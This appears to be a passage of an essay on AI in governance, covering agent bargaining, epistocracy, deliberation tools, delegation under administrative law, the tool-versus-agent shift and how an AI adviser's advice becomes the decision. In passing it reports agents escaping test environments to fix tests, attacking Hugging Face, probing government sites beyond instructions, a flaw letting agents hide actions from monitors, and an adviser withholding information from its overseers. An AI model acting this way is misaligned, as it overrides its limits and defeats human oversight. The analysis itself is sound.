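A market gives more weight to people who can pay more. Krier replies that agents would help poor people most, because they now find it hardest to organise. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone he would keep out. Krier suggests giving vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, to people who cannot afford a good agent, or giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power. He expects agents to become cheap anyway and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

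The comparison with phones is weak because a better negotiator on the other side of a deal can cost me money, whereas my neighbour's better phone does not make mine work any worse. Haiku's users in Project Deal lost money in this way. They also gave little sign of knowing that they had done worse, which is some evidence against Krier's expectation that people will quickly identify and abandon agents that serve them badly.

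The gap between agents might close if cheap ones became good enough for most purposes. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefits of extra quality to diminish eventually. Until then, agents may cost more when more is at stake, if more computing power improves their performance. A voucher for a basic agent would then be of limited use against a property company with a much stronger one. To make the bargaining fair, the voucher would have to pay for an agent about as good as the company's.

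### Costs that do useful work

Some transaction costs are worth keeping. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website observes that employers can learn something about how much an applicant wants a job from the effort of applying. When AI can write a thousand tailored applications, employers learn less from each one. Shahidi and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an action comes to take almost no effort, and they add that employers may have to spend more on sorting through applications. Each applicant gains by sending more applications, but everyone may be worse off when all applicants do it.

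They expect platforms to respond by charging for some actions, such as posting on social media. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for visits. A small charge can restore the signal, but it discourages poor applicants more than rich ones. A limit on the number of applications would treat them more equally. Krier's option fee is also a charge meant to keep people honest, so his scheme would deliberately add some frictions while removing others.

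Bargaining through AI agents may have other limits as well. Another reader argues that a supplier often won't want to negotiate with every customer, even if refusing means losing some of them. He would rely more on large intermediary institutions than on millions of separate bargains. A third remarks that much of what Krier describes is already possible and that people hate it. People may dislike having to name a price for a quiet evening even when an agent negotiates for them.

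### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

All of Krier's bargains depend on a state that enforces contracts and respects property, so it matters whether people could bargain with the state itself. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, rulers and citizens would agree to drop any policy that did more harm than good, and share the gain. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that they often cannot make such deals. People who hold political power cannot commit themselves to future actions, because no outside body is strong enough to make them keep their word.

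Suppose a mayor receives 10 a year from a bus monopoly that leaves everyone else 50 worse off. The residents could offer him 20 a year to end it. But after taking their money, he could grant a new monopoly to another company. If he gave up his power over the buses first, the residents could stop paying him. Both sides would gain from the deal, but better negotiators would not help, because neither side can trust the other to keep it.

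*The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument with a laboratory experiment. Groups reached better outcomes when participants had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some participants had them, and even when using them required a shift in political power.

Krier calls this a tricky challenge and offers two countermeasures. If agents publicly record every price and payment, a government will find it harder to hide property seizures and bribes. He would also use AI to audit public spending, detect corruption and resolve disputes. Both measures would help where voters, judges or rival officials can already punish a government, because those people would learn of abuses sooner, but they would help much less where the ruler controls the courts and the police. Auditing software might show residents within minutes that the mayor had kept their clean-air fees, but somebody with power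 over the mayor would still have to make him return the money.

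## The case for an AI that advises while people decide

Bargaining agents need a government above them to enforce their deals. That government could also ask AI for advice while leaving decisions to elected people. The welfare argument for a ruling AI also supports this arrangement, since good advice can help people without being forced on them. Some philosophers go further and hold that an AI would have no right to rule merely because it governed better than any council.

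### Knowing better and having the right to command

The argument they oppose is an old one, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If there are such answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. Therefore the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny the first step or the second. A very capable AI would make the second harder to deny, because the "elite" could be a system that actually knew more than everyone else. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) attacks the third step instead. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better judges of them. But he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", because he thinks it is a fallacy to infer authority from expertise.

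A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund doubts that expertise can supply it, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, he argues, that would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund holds that a justification for rule must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A view can qualify without being true, though some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, do not qualify.

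Estlund also thinks a procedure must tend to produce good decisions as well as be fair. A government that settled every issue by flipping a coin would give all citizens exactly the same influence, namely none, but nobody would accept it. He draws an analogy with jury trials. A jailer may not release a convicted man whom he privately believes innocent, but only because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. In the same way, a democratic law can bind people even when it is somewhat unjust, because it comes from a procedure that does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. Estlund allows that rule by experts might be more accurate still.

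### When better results might be enough

That last concession troubles Estlund's critics. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agrees in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people, but says that some bosses are legitimate for reasons other than superior knowledge. Caplan responds in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that the appeal to general acceptability is close to a circular defence of democracy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that the philosopher Jason Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that rule by the well informed is at least less unjust than universal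 suffrage.

Estlund must accept that results count for something, since he rejects deciding by coin flip. The dispute is about how much better the results must be to outweigh other people's doubts. Suppose a council has failed to order an evacuation before one in five dangerous floods, while over ten years an AI has missed one in 200 and raised fewer false alarms. A family living by the river has a strong reason to want the AI's warnings obeyed. After ten years of checked forecasts, it may no longer be reasonable to doubt the AI's skill. If so, its expertise would pass Estlund's own test.

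This is a good reply where events show who was right. It is much weaker if the AI must decide which village to flood to save the town, because no later measurement will show that it chose correctly. Even for ordinary warnings, the council could pass a rule that officials follow the AI's forecasts, and repeal it if the forecasts got worse. This would protect the family without giving the AI power that people could not take back.

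### Drafting a statement that a divided group accepts

The right to decide is worth more if advice improves the decisions, and researchers have tested several kinds of advisory AI. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps people who disagree find a statement they can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

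Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then used the criticisms to write new drafts for another vote.

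To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

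The groups also became less divided. If a group splits 80% to 20% on a question, the gap is 60 percentage points. The average gap grew by about eight points after people used the system. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People in another 75 groups, who only read and rated one another's opinions, did not move closer together. But opinions seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

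An adviser that produced agreement by ignoring dissenters would be dangerous. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the criticisms. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. After deliberation, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so the agreement participants reached was not necessarily better informed than their earlier views.

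The researchers vetted the questions and chose the objective, which was the group's endorsement. Participants could criticise a statement, rank it last or ignore it, and no statement was binding.

### Larger groups and real consultations

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to treating democracy's troubles as problems for technology to fix, because they think this depoliticises them. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated Volpe's objection. They say that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. That is true of some statements,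 but a system that selects for endorsement may leave out disagreements that people would prefer not to read about.

The risk to minorities grows when the group is a whole city. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 responses on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, and asked respondents whether they held a minority view. Every language model tested wrote summaries that represented minority opinions less well than others. The models didn't use a simulated election, so these findings don't contradict the Habermas Machine's results. But they suggest that its fairness depends on its design, and governments may well buy something simpler.

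Governments are already using AI to analyse public comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins in Colorado used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly contested land-use question. California's state programme, Engaged California, began with the rebuilding of Los Angeles after the fires of 2025. Weinberg warns that if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into "community impact" or drop them. Officials reading the summary would then decide without knowing what they had missed. Weinberg proposes showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes.

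Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest building a large deliberation out of small ones. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their point was dropped. The researchers have not yet tested this, and they acknowledge that statements written to please very large groups might contain little of substance.

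Other recent experiments put an AI facilitator into a live group chat, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people divided money among charities. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with each of two styles of AI facilitation, and they felt no more heard with the AI. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 participants had to identify the best candidate. An AI that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the relevant information. In half of its groups, at least two members had access to everything that made the right candidate stand out. An adviser can therefore improve what a group knows without making its members happier with the discussion, or the reverse.

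All these systems still require people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to stay separate from formal decisions, because people change their minds and come to understand opponents only by taking part. If my representative reaches a compromise with yours, neither of us has heard the other's reasons, so we may be less willing to accept the result and less able to notice if it is bad.

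### A redistribution rule that people voted on

An AI can also advise by proposing a complete policy. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI design a rule for sharing money and then let people vote on it. In each round of their game, four players received coins and chose how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

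Suppose one player has ten coins and pays in five, while the other three have four coins each and pay in all of them. The 17 coins grow to 27.2. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones, which would divide the fund as follows:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
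| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing. The second rule preserves the inequality the players started with. The third helps poor players, but it can lead the rich player to stop contributing, which leaves less for everybody.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI then searched by trial and error for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. The rule it found resembled the third one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

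Next, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of its rivals, then voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. In the most unequal games it got 47.4% against the third rule, though the gap from an even split could be due to chance. The researchers also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. 63.3% of players preferred the AI to these trained people.

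The researchers chose popularity as the AI's goal but let the players judge what was fair. If three of four players voted for a rule, there was a 75% chance that the group would play its final rounds under it. An outvoted player could not leave the game, but she could keep her coins. When the researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, it favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich player stopped contributing. Everyone ended up worse off, and 57.2% of players preferred the original AI's rule.

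Popularity is still a risky objective, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, because a majority may vote for a rule that mistreats a minority. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and would have elected people put policies into effect. The players had just spent ten rounds under each rule when they voted. Real voters would have a harder task because they can't try out two tax systems before choosing between them.

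### Tax schedules for simulated workers

A simulation might provide some of that missing experience. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built an artificial economy in which AI workers tried to get the most out of their income after tax, while an AI planner learned to set the tax rates. Training both is difficult because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve, so the researchers first let the workers practise under random taxes, then had both sides learn together.

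In a simple economy where economists can calculate the best tax schedule, the planner found the same schedule. In more complex economies, it did better than the standard schedules the researchers tried, both on total welfare and on the trade-off between equality and output. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the learned schedule remained effective even when workers behaved strategically to reduce their tax, but describes this only as a preliminary suggestion that the method could work in the real world.

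*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on how the researchers define welfare, and on people not responding in ways that the model leaves out. Suppose one schedule leaves two workers with £20,000 and £100,000, and another leaves them with £40,000 and £70,000. The first is better if every pound counts equally, because the total is £10,000 higher, but the second is better if every doubling of income counts equally. A government that asked for "the optimal tax" and received a single schedule might not notice that the programmer had chosen between these definitions for it. It could instead ask for the best schedule under each definition and debate the difference.

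As for the second problem, the researchers chose the objective, and the simulated workers could refuse only by changing how they worked and earned within the program. Real workers might also emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the government out. Koster's second AI shows the risk of relying on such a planner, because it too learned from simulated players who maximised their own returns, and its rule went wrong when applied to real people.

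### What a council could delegate, and on what terms

A council that trusted a system's advice might want to let it make some decisions directly. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law, which governs the expert agencies that Congress creates. He writes about using AI to govern AI, but the underlying problem applies more widely. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that gave it power or the courts that review it, and it may drift from its purpose.

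Suppose the city council wants an AI to set the charge for diesel lorries on every street each morning. Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. "Improve the city's air" would be a poor principle for the AI, because it would leave the AI to decide how clean the air should be and who should pay for it. The council could instead set a pollution limit for every street, tell the AI to meet it at the lowest total cost to hauliers, and cap the charge at £30. The council might then notice that the cheapest solution sends most of the lorries past one housing estate, and add a rule against that.

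For "major questions", Congress has to be extremely explicit about any power it hands over. Shutting the factory would be a major question for this city because several hundred jobs are at stake, so the council should vote on it and use the AI only for advice. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds for AI may also be major questions. But he thinks an AI could work out a proposed threshold if it had clear guidance and perhaps if an accountable person accepted or rejected the result.

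An agency must give its real reasons and consider the whole record of evidence, so that a court can check how it decided even if the judges could not have made the decision themselves. If the charge on one street doubled, the AI would have to publish the sensor readings, the forecast and the options it rejected. It would be harder to know whether the published reasons were the real ones. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check by examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, and that this might eventually offer more assurance than people get from human officials. Nobody should count on that yet, but the council could rerun the same decision with only the name of the street changed, which is impossible with an official.

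Agencies also have to announce new rules and consider the public's comments. Hauliers and residents could not usefully comment on each morning's charge, but they could comment on the method for setting it before it took effect and whenever it changed. A driver might point out that the obvious detour passes a primary school at a quarter to nine, which no air-quality sensor would reveal. The AI would have to respond, and the council could compare its response with what it then did.

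Finally, somebody outside the agency must be able to review its decisions. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. By the same logic, a tribunal, rather than the AI, should decide what the AI's by-law permits, and could suspend the charges if the AI had exceeded its powers. Caputo also recommends that humans approve very large changes. For any of this to work, the city would need an ordinary fixed charge to fall back on and staff who still knew how to run it.

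With those safeguards, the AI would do more than advise, because its charges would take effect without daily approval. It still would not rule, since the council could overrule it in practice. The arrangement also fits Estlund's argument. Drivers would have to pay because an elected council had passed the by-law, and the AI's expertise would only explain why the council chose to use it.

Caputo calls his framework preliminary, and human agencies are easier to supervise than AI systems. Officials can testify, resign or go to prison, and they usually work slowly enough for a court to intervene. An AI could reset thousands of charges before a tribunal heard the first complaint. An AI's formal title is also a poor guide to its power. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but the system's power depends on whether officials can and do refuse its proposals. If the city's officers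 approved all 400 large changes the AI proposed in a year, the council could not tell from that figure alone whether the AI had been right every time or the officers had stopped checking.

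## Whether competition turns tools into agents

Competition could drive out AI tools and advisers even if most people preferred them. If one haulage firm lets an AI book loads and set prices without waiting for a manager, its rivals may have to do the same or lose customers. A council, by contrast, can have an officer check every change to its lorry charges without losing residents to a faster council. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will replace tools and advisers with agents, because agents are worth more to their owners than tools and also become more intelligent.

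### What a human check costs

People rarely want advice for its own sake. In Gwern's example, a driver would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. A tool leaves the last step to a person, who becomes the slowest part of the process as the tool improves. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step helps only in proportion to the time that step took.

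Suppose a haulage firm's AI takes an hour to plan the day's routes, and a manager takes 30 minutes to check the plan.

| AI's time | Total with the check | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 6 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 30.6 minutes | 51 times |

With the manager's 30-minute check in place, the firm could never plan more than three times as fast as it did at first, even if the AI planned instantly. If the AI needs *a* minutes and the manager needs *h*, dropping the check makes planning 1 + *h*/*a* times as fast, and this speedup grows without limit as *a* shrinks. When *a* is small enough, the firm might even prefer a slightly worse AI that works alone.

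But a firm can greatly reduce supervision without giving it up. Ten managers could check ten plans at once, although no single plan would be ready sooner. A manager could also check only one plan in ten, which with the six-minute AI would cut the average time per plan from 36 minutes to 9.

The check may also prevent expensive mistakes. Suppose it costs £20 per plan, and one plan in 1,000 has a fault that only a person would notice. If the fault would cost the firm £100,000, the check saves an average of £100 per plan and is worth keeping. Now suppose the fault sends a fuel tanker past a school, and £95,000 of the damage falls on other people. The check then saves the firm only £5 per plan, so the firm drops it, although the town would want it kept. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, the firm would keep the check. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters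 may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Eventually the person may add nothing. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. Chess suits this argument unusually well because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. In other work, a person may still have information the program lacks, so a manager who knows that a bridge closed this morning can improve a route plan.

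### Learning by acting

The other half of Gwern's argument is that acting can make an AI more intelligent. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps. For example, a program that learns from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat may call everything a dog, while one that can request more cat photos will learn faster. AlphaGo began by predicting human players' moves in the board game Go, but it rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. A robot arm trained only on recordings of random movements would have almost no successful grips to learn from, so it has to try things and build on what works.

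These examples are convincing, but they use "action" very broadly. Asking for a photo or playing a practice game gives a system no power over money or machinery. A laboratory could let an AI choose which compound to test next while a chemist ordered the materials and ran the test. Language models also acquire most of their knowledge without acting, by predicting a fixed body of text. This half of the argument is therefore a stronger case for letting AI take part in its own training than for letting it act freely in the world.

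*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. If training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence, a developer who wanted only a better problem-solver might get something closer to an agent.

### How far the shift has gone

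Eleven years after Karnofsky proposed tool AI, an online discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, compared his proposal with Gwern's forecast. One participant credited Karnofsky with anticipating systems like ChatGPT, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete about half the time, where length is the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this length rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at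 about 16 hours.

Developers also use their own agents heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people. A November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

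These are OpenAI's own figures, and OpenAI sells agents. An agent can also run for hours without achieving much. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

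If METR is right, the finding supports only part of Gwern's case. AI gave Anthropic a large advantage, which its rivals will want to match. But AI worked there mainly as an assistant, so Anthropic seems to have gained much of the benefit while its researchers stayed involved. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

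### Where agents still need people

A 50% success rate is a low standard for an AI working alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure does not address reliability at all. On METR's chart for 80% success, Mythos Preview manages tasks of about four hours, compared with 16 hours at 50%.

Agents find real work harder than the tests. Naam estimates from company data that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure already allows for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. He finds that forecasters would project task lengths more than thirty times longer from test scores. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may finish the same job much faster, but Naam thinks this explains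 a tenfold difference at most.

How much help agents need depends on the work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. According to the September report, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

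People also still supply most of the ideas, although this may be changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

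Agents are not always cheaper than people either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's comparison of agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, on each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The best models were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, and some made no real progress. The volunteers had already made the program very fast, leaving few easy improvements, and more capable models have appeared since.

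Other companies may adopt agents more slowly than AI developers, whose staff understand the systems and can repair them. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their hesitation is sensible when mistakes are expensive and hard to detect. It also fits the haulage firm's calculation, in which the firm stops checking routes only when the AI is fast and its errors cost little.

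### When a developer stops its own agents

OpenAI, a leading developer, paused training on its best models twice in 2026, so competition is not irresistible. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It paused again in September, after agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions over the summer (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

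Both pauses were short. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and using teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. It went back to building agents, with tighter controls. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

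In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. One week at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that restricting a single model mostly redirects development. A firm that restricts itself also has to worry about how its rivals use their chips.

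The pauses show that a company can resist the pressure when its agents cause a public scandal and threaten its own systems. They give much less reason to expect restraint when an agent makes money and the harm is gradual or falls on someone else.

### Whether safe predictors would come too late

This pressure creates a problem for Bengio's Scientist AI, a safe predictor that nobody has yet built, while developers are already using agents to build the next generation of agents. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or unforeseen bottlenecks could intervene. If he is even roughly right, Scientist AI might arrive after the systems it was supposed to replace had become too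 capable to control.

In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio calls the push to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" and says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. But he says his approach can work "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned systems become powerful enough to cause terrible problems. He made that estimate in January 2026, before METR reported its findings on Anthropic.

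The stronger part of his answer is that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents instead of replacing them. This would also ease the limit on human review. If a predictor could check the haulage firm's plan in one second, where a person takes 30 minutes, the firm would lose almost nothing by keeping the check, so competition would be much less of an obstacle.

The predictor would still have to be good enough to judge agents that may be more capable than it is, and companies would have to install it before they relied on agents for everything. A weak early version could help against familiar dangers, such as an agent trying to break into another company's computers, but it would be much less reliable against a new kind of attack. Bengio's reply therefore makes the timing less demanding, but someone would still need to slow the most capable agents if the predictor is late.

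### From agent to ruler

Even if agents outcompete tools, they don't gain authority as long as their owners can still overrule or replace them. Competition rewards a firm for no longer approving each plan, but it offers no similar reward for giving up the power to change the AI's instructions or switch suppliers. OpenAI's researchers hand a great deal of work to AI, but the company says people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system.

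The further step is losing the ability to take decisions back, which competition can cause indirectly. Suppose haulage firms earn a profit of 4% of revenue after spending 2% on staff who could run the routes without the AI. A firm that dismisses those staff earns 6%, or can cut its prices. The staff bring in nothing in an ordinary year, so keeping them looks wasteful. After ten years there may be nobody at any of the firms who knows how to plan the routes, and an AI that managers could once have overruled will in practice have the final say. If the same thing happened across the economy, people could gradually lose power without any system seizing it. A government could prevent this in haulage by requiring every firm to keep such staff, so that none lost business by doing so.

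A tool AI's own plans might also lead people to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool's best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is itself one of the best resources a plan can use. An honest plan to clear a city's air might recommend putting the AI in charge of the traffic lights. The council could refuse, but if the forecast was right, the air would be dirtier as a result.

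War is the hardest case because no government can impose such a rule on both sides. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure seemed to be leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people would audit only afterwards. A commander would still have the right to overrule the AI and ground a fleet of such drones, but doing so might mean losing the war if the enemy's fleet also acted without waiting for people.

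## Whether an adviser's advice becomes the decision

A city council may adopt everything its AI adviser recommends because no councillor knows enough to object, even though the council, unlike a commander at war, has no enemy to keep pace with. Such a council still has the right to command but has stopped using it, so Estlund's point that greater knowledge gives nobody that right doesn't help.

### Who decides when one side knows more

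*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how an adviser's advice becomes the decision in companies and governments. A principal has formal authority and an agent advises her, but real authority depends on which of them is informed.

Suppose the council is the principal and an AI is the agent. The council can choose one project from several that look alike until somebody studies them. With probability *E*, it learns what every project would bring and picks its favourite, whatever the AI recommends. Otherwise it learns nothing. The AI learns what every project would bring with probability *e*, and recommends the one it favours. An uninformed council accepts the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous, while the recommended one should do the council at least some good. If neither side is informed, no project goes ahead.

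The AI's choice therefore prevails in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If *e* is 0.95, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the council is informed (*E*) | Council's choice prevails | AI's choice prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

The council has the same legal powers in both rows and can reverse any recommendation, but in the second row it rarely has a reason to.

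### When following advice does harm

Whether this harms the council depends on how closely the AI's aims match its own. Let *B* be what the council gains from its own favourite project, and let α be the fraction of *B* that it gains, on average, from the AI's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between the two. Before counting the cost of becoming informed, the council can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

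If *B* is 100 and *e* is still 0.95, this gives:

| | α = 0.9 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.8 | 97.1 | 85.7 |
| *E* = 0.1 | 87.0 | 35.7 |

By knowing little, the council loses only about 10 with a congruent adviser but 50 with the other adviser. If the staff it would need to know more cost 15, they are worth hiring only with the other adviser.

In the model, a small increase in *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* times the increase. The council therefore has less reason to study projects for itself as the AI becomes better informed or more congruent. This is sensible if the council knows α, as the model assumes, but a real council has to guess. If it believes that α is 0.9 when it is 0.3, it saves 15 on staff, loses 50 on bad projects, and no longer employs the people who might have noticed. The basic model also assumes that the AI's favourite project never leaves the council worse off than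 doing nothing. Without that assumption, the losses from automatic approval could be far larger than in this example.

Aghion and Tirole find one advantage in a boss who knows little. A subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects, so a firm may even do best when its managers have slightly too much to supervise. This is a much weaker reason to leave an AI alone, because nobody has to promise software more influence to make it search. The company that sells the software might invest more in it if clients follow the software's advice, but that is a reason to pay the company well rather than to follow the advice.

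Several ordinary conditions reduce *E*. Overloaded principals learn less about each decision. Urgency has the same effect because, as Aghion and Tirole show, a principal with little time makes only a cursory check. Sharing responsibility often reduces *E* too, because each of 40 councillors has to do all the work of reading a report but gets only a fraction of the benefit. An AI adviser can easily overload a principal by producing 50 well-argued recommendations a day.

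An AI adviser may also have a reason to keep the council uninformed. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's does better by withholding information that would help her investigate, because an informed boss would overrule him. An AI with no preference about the outcome would not have this motive.

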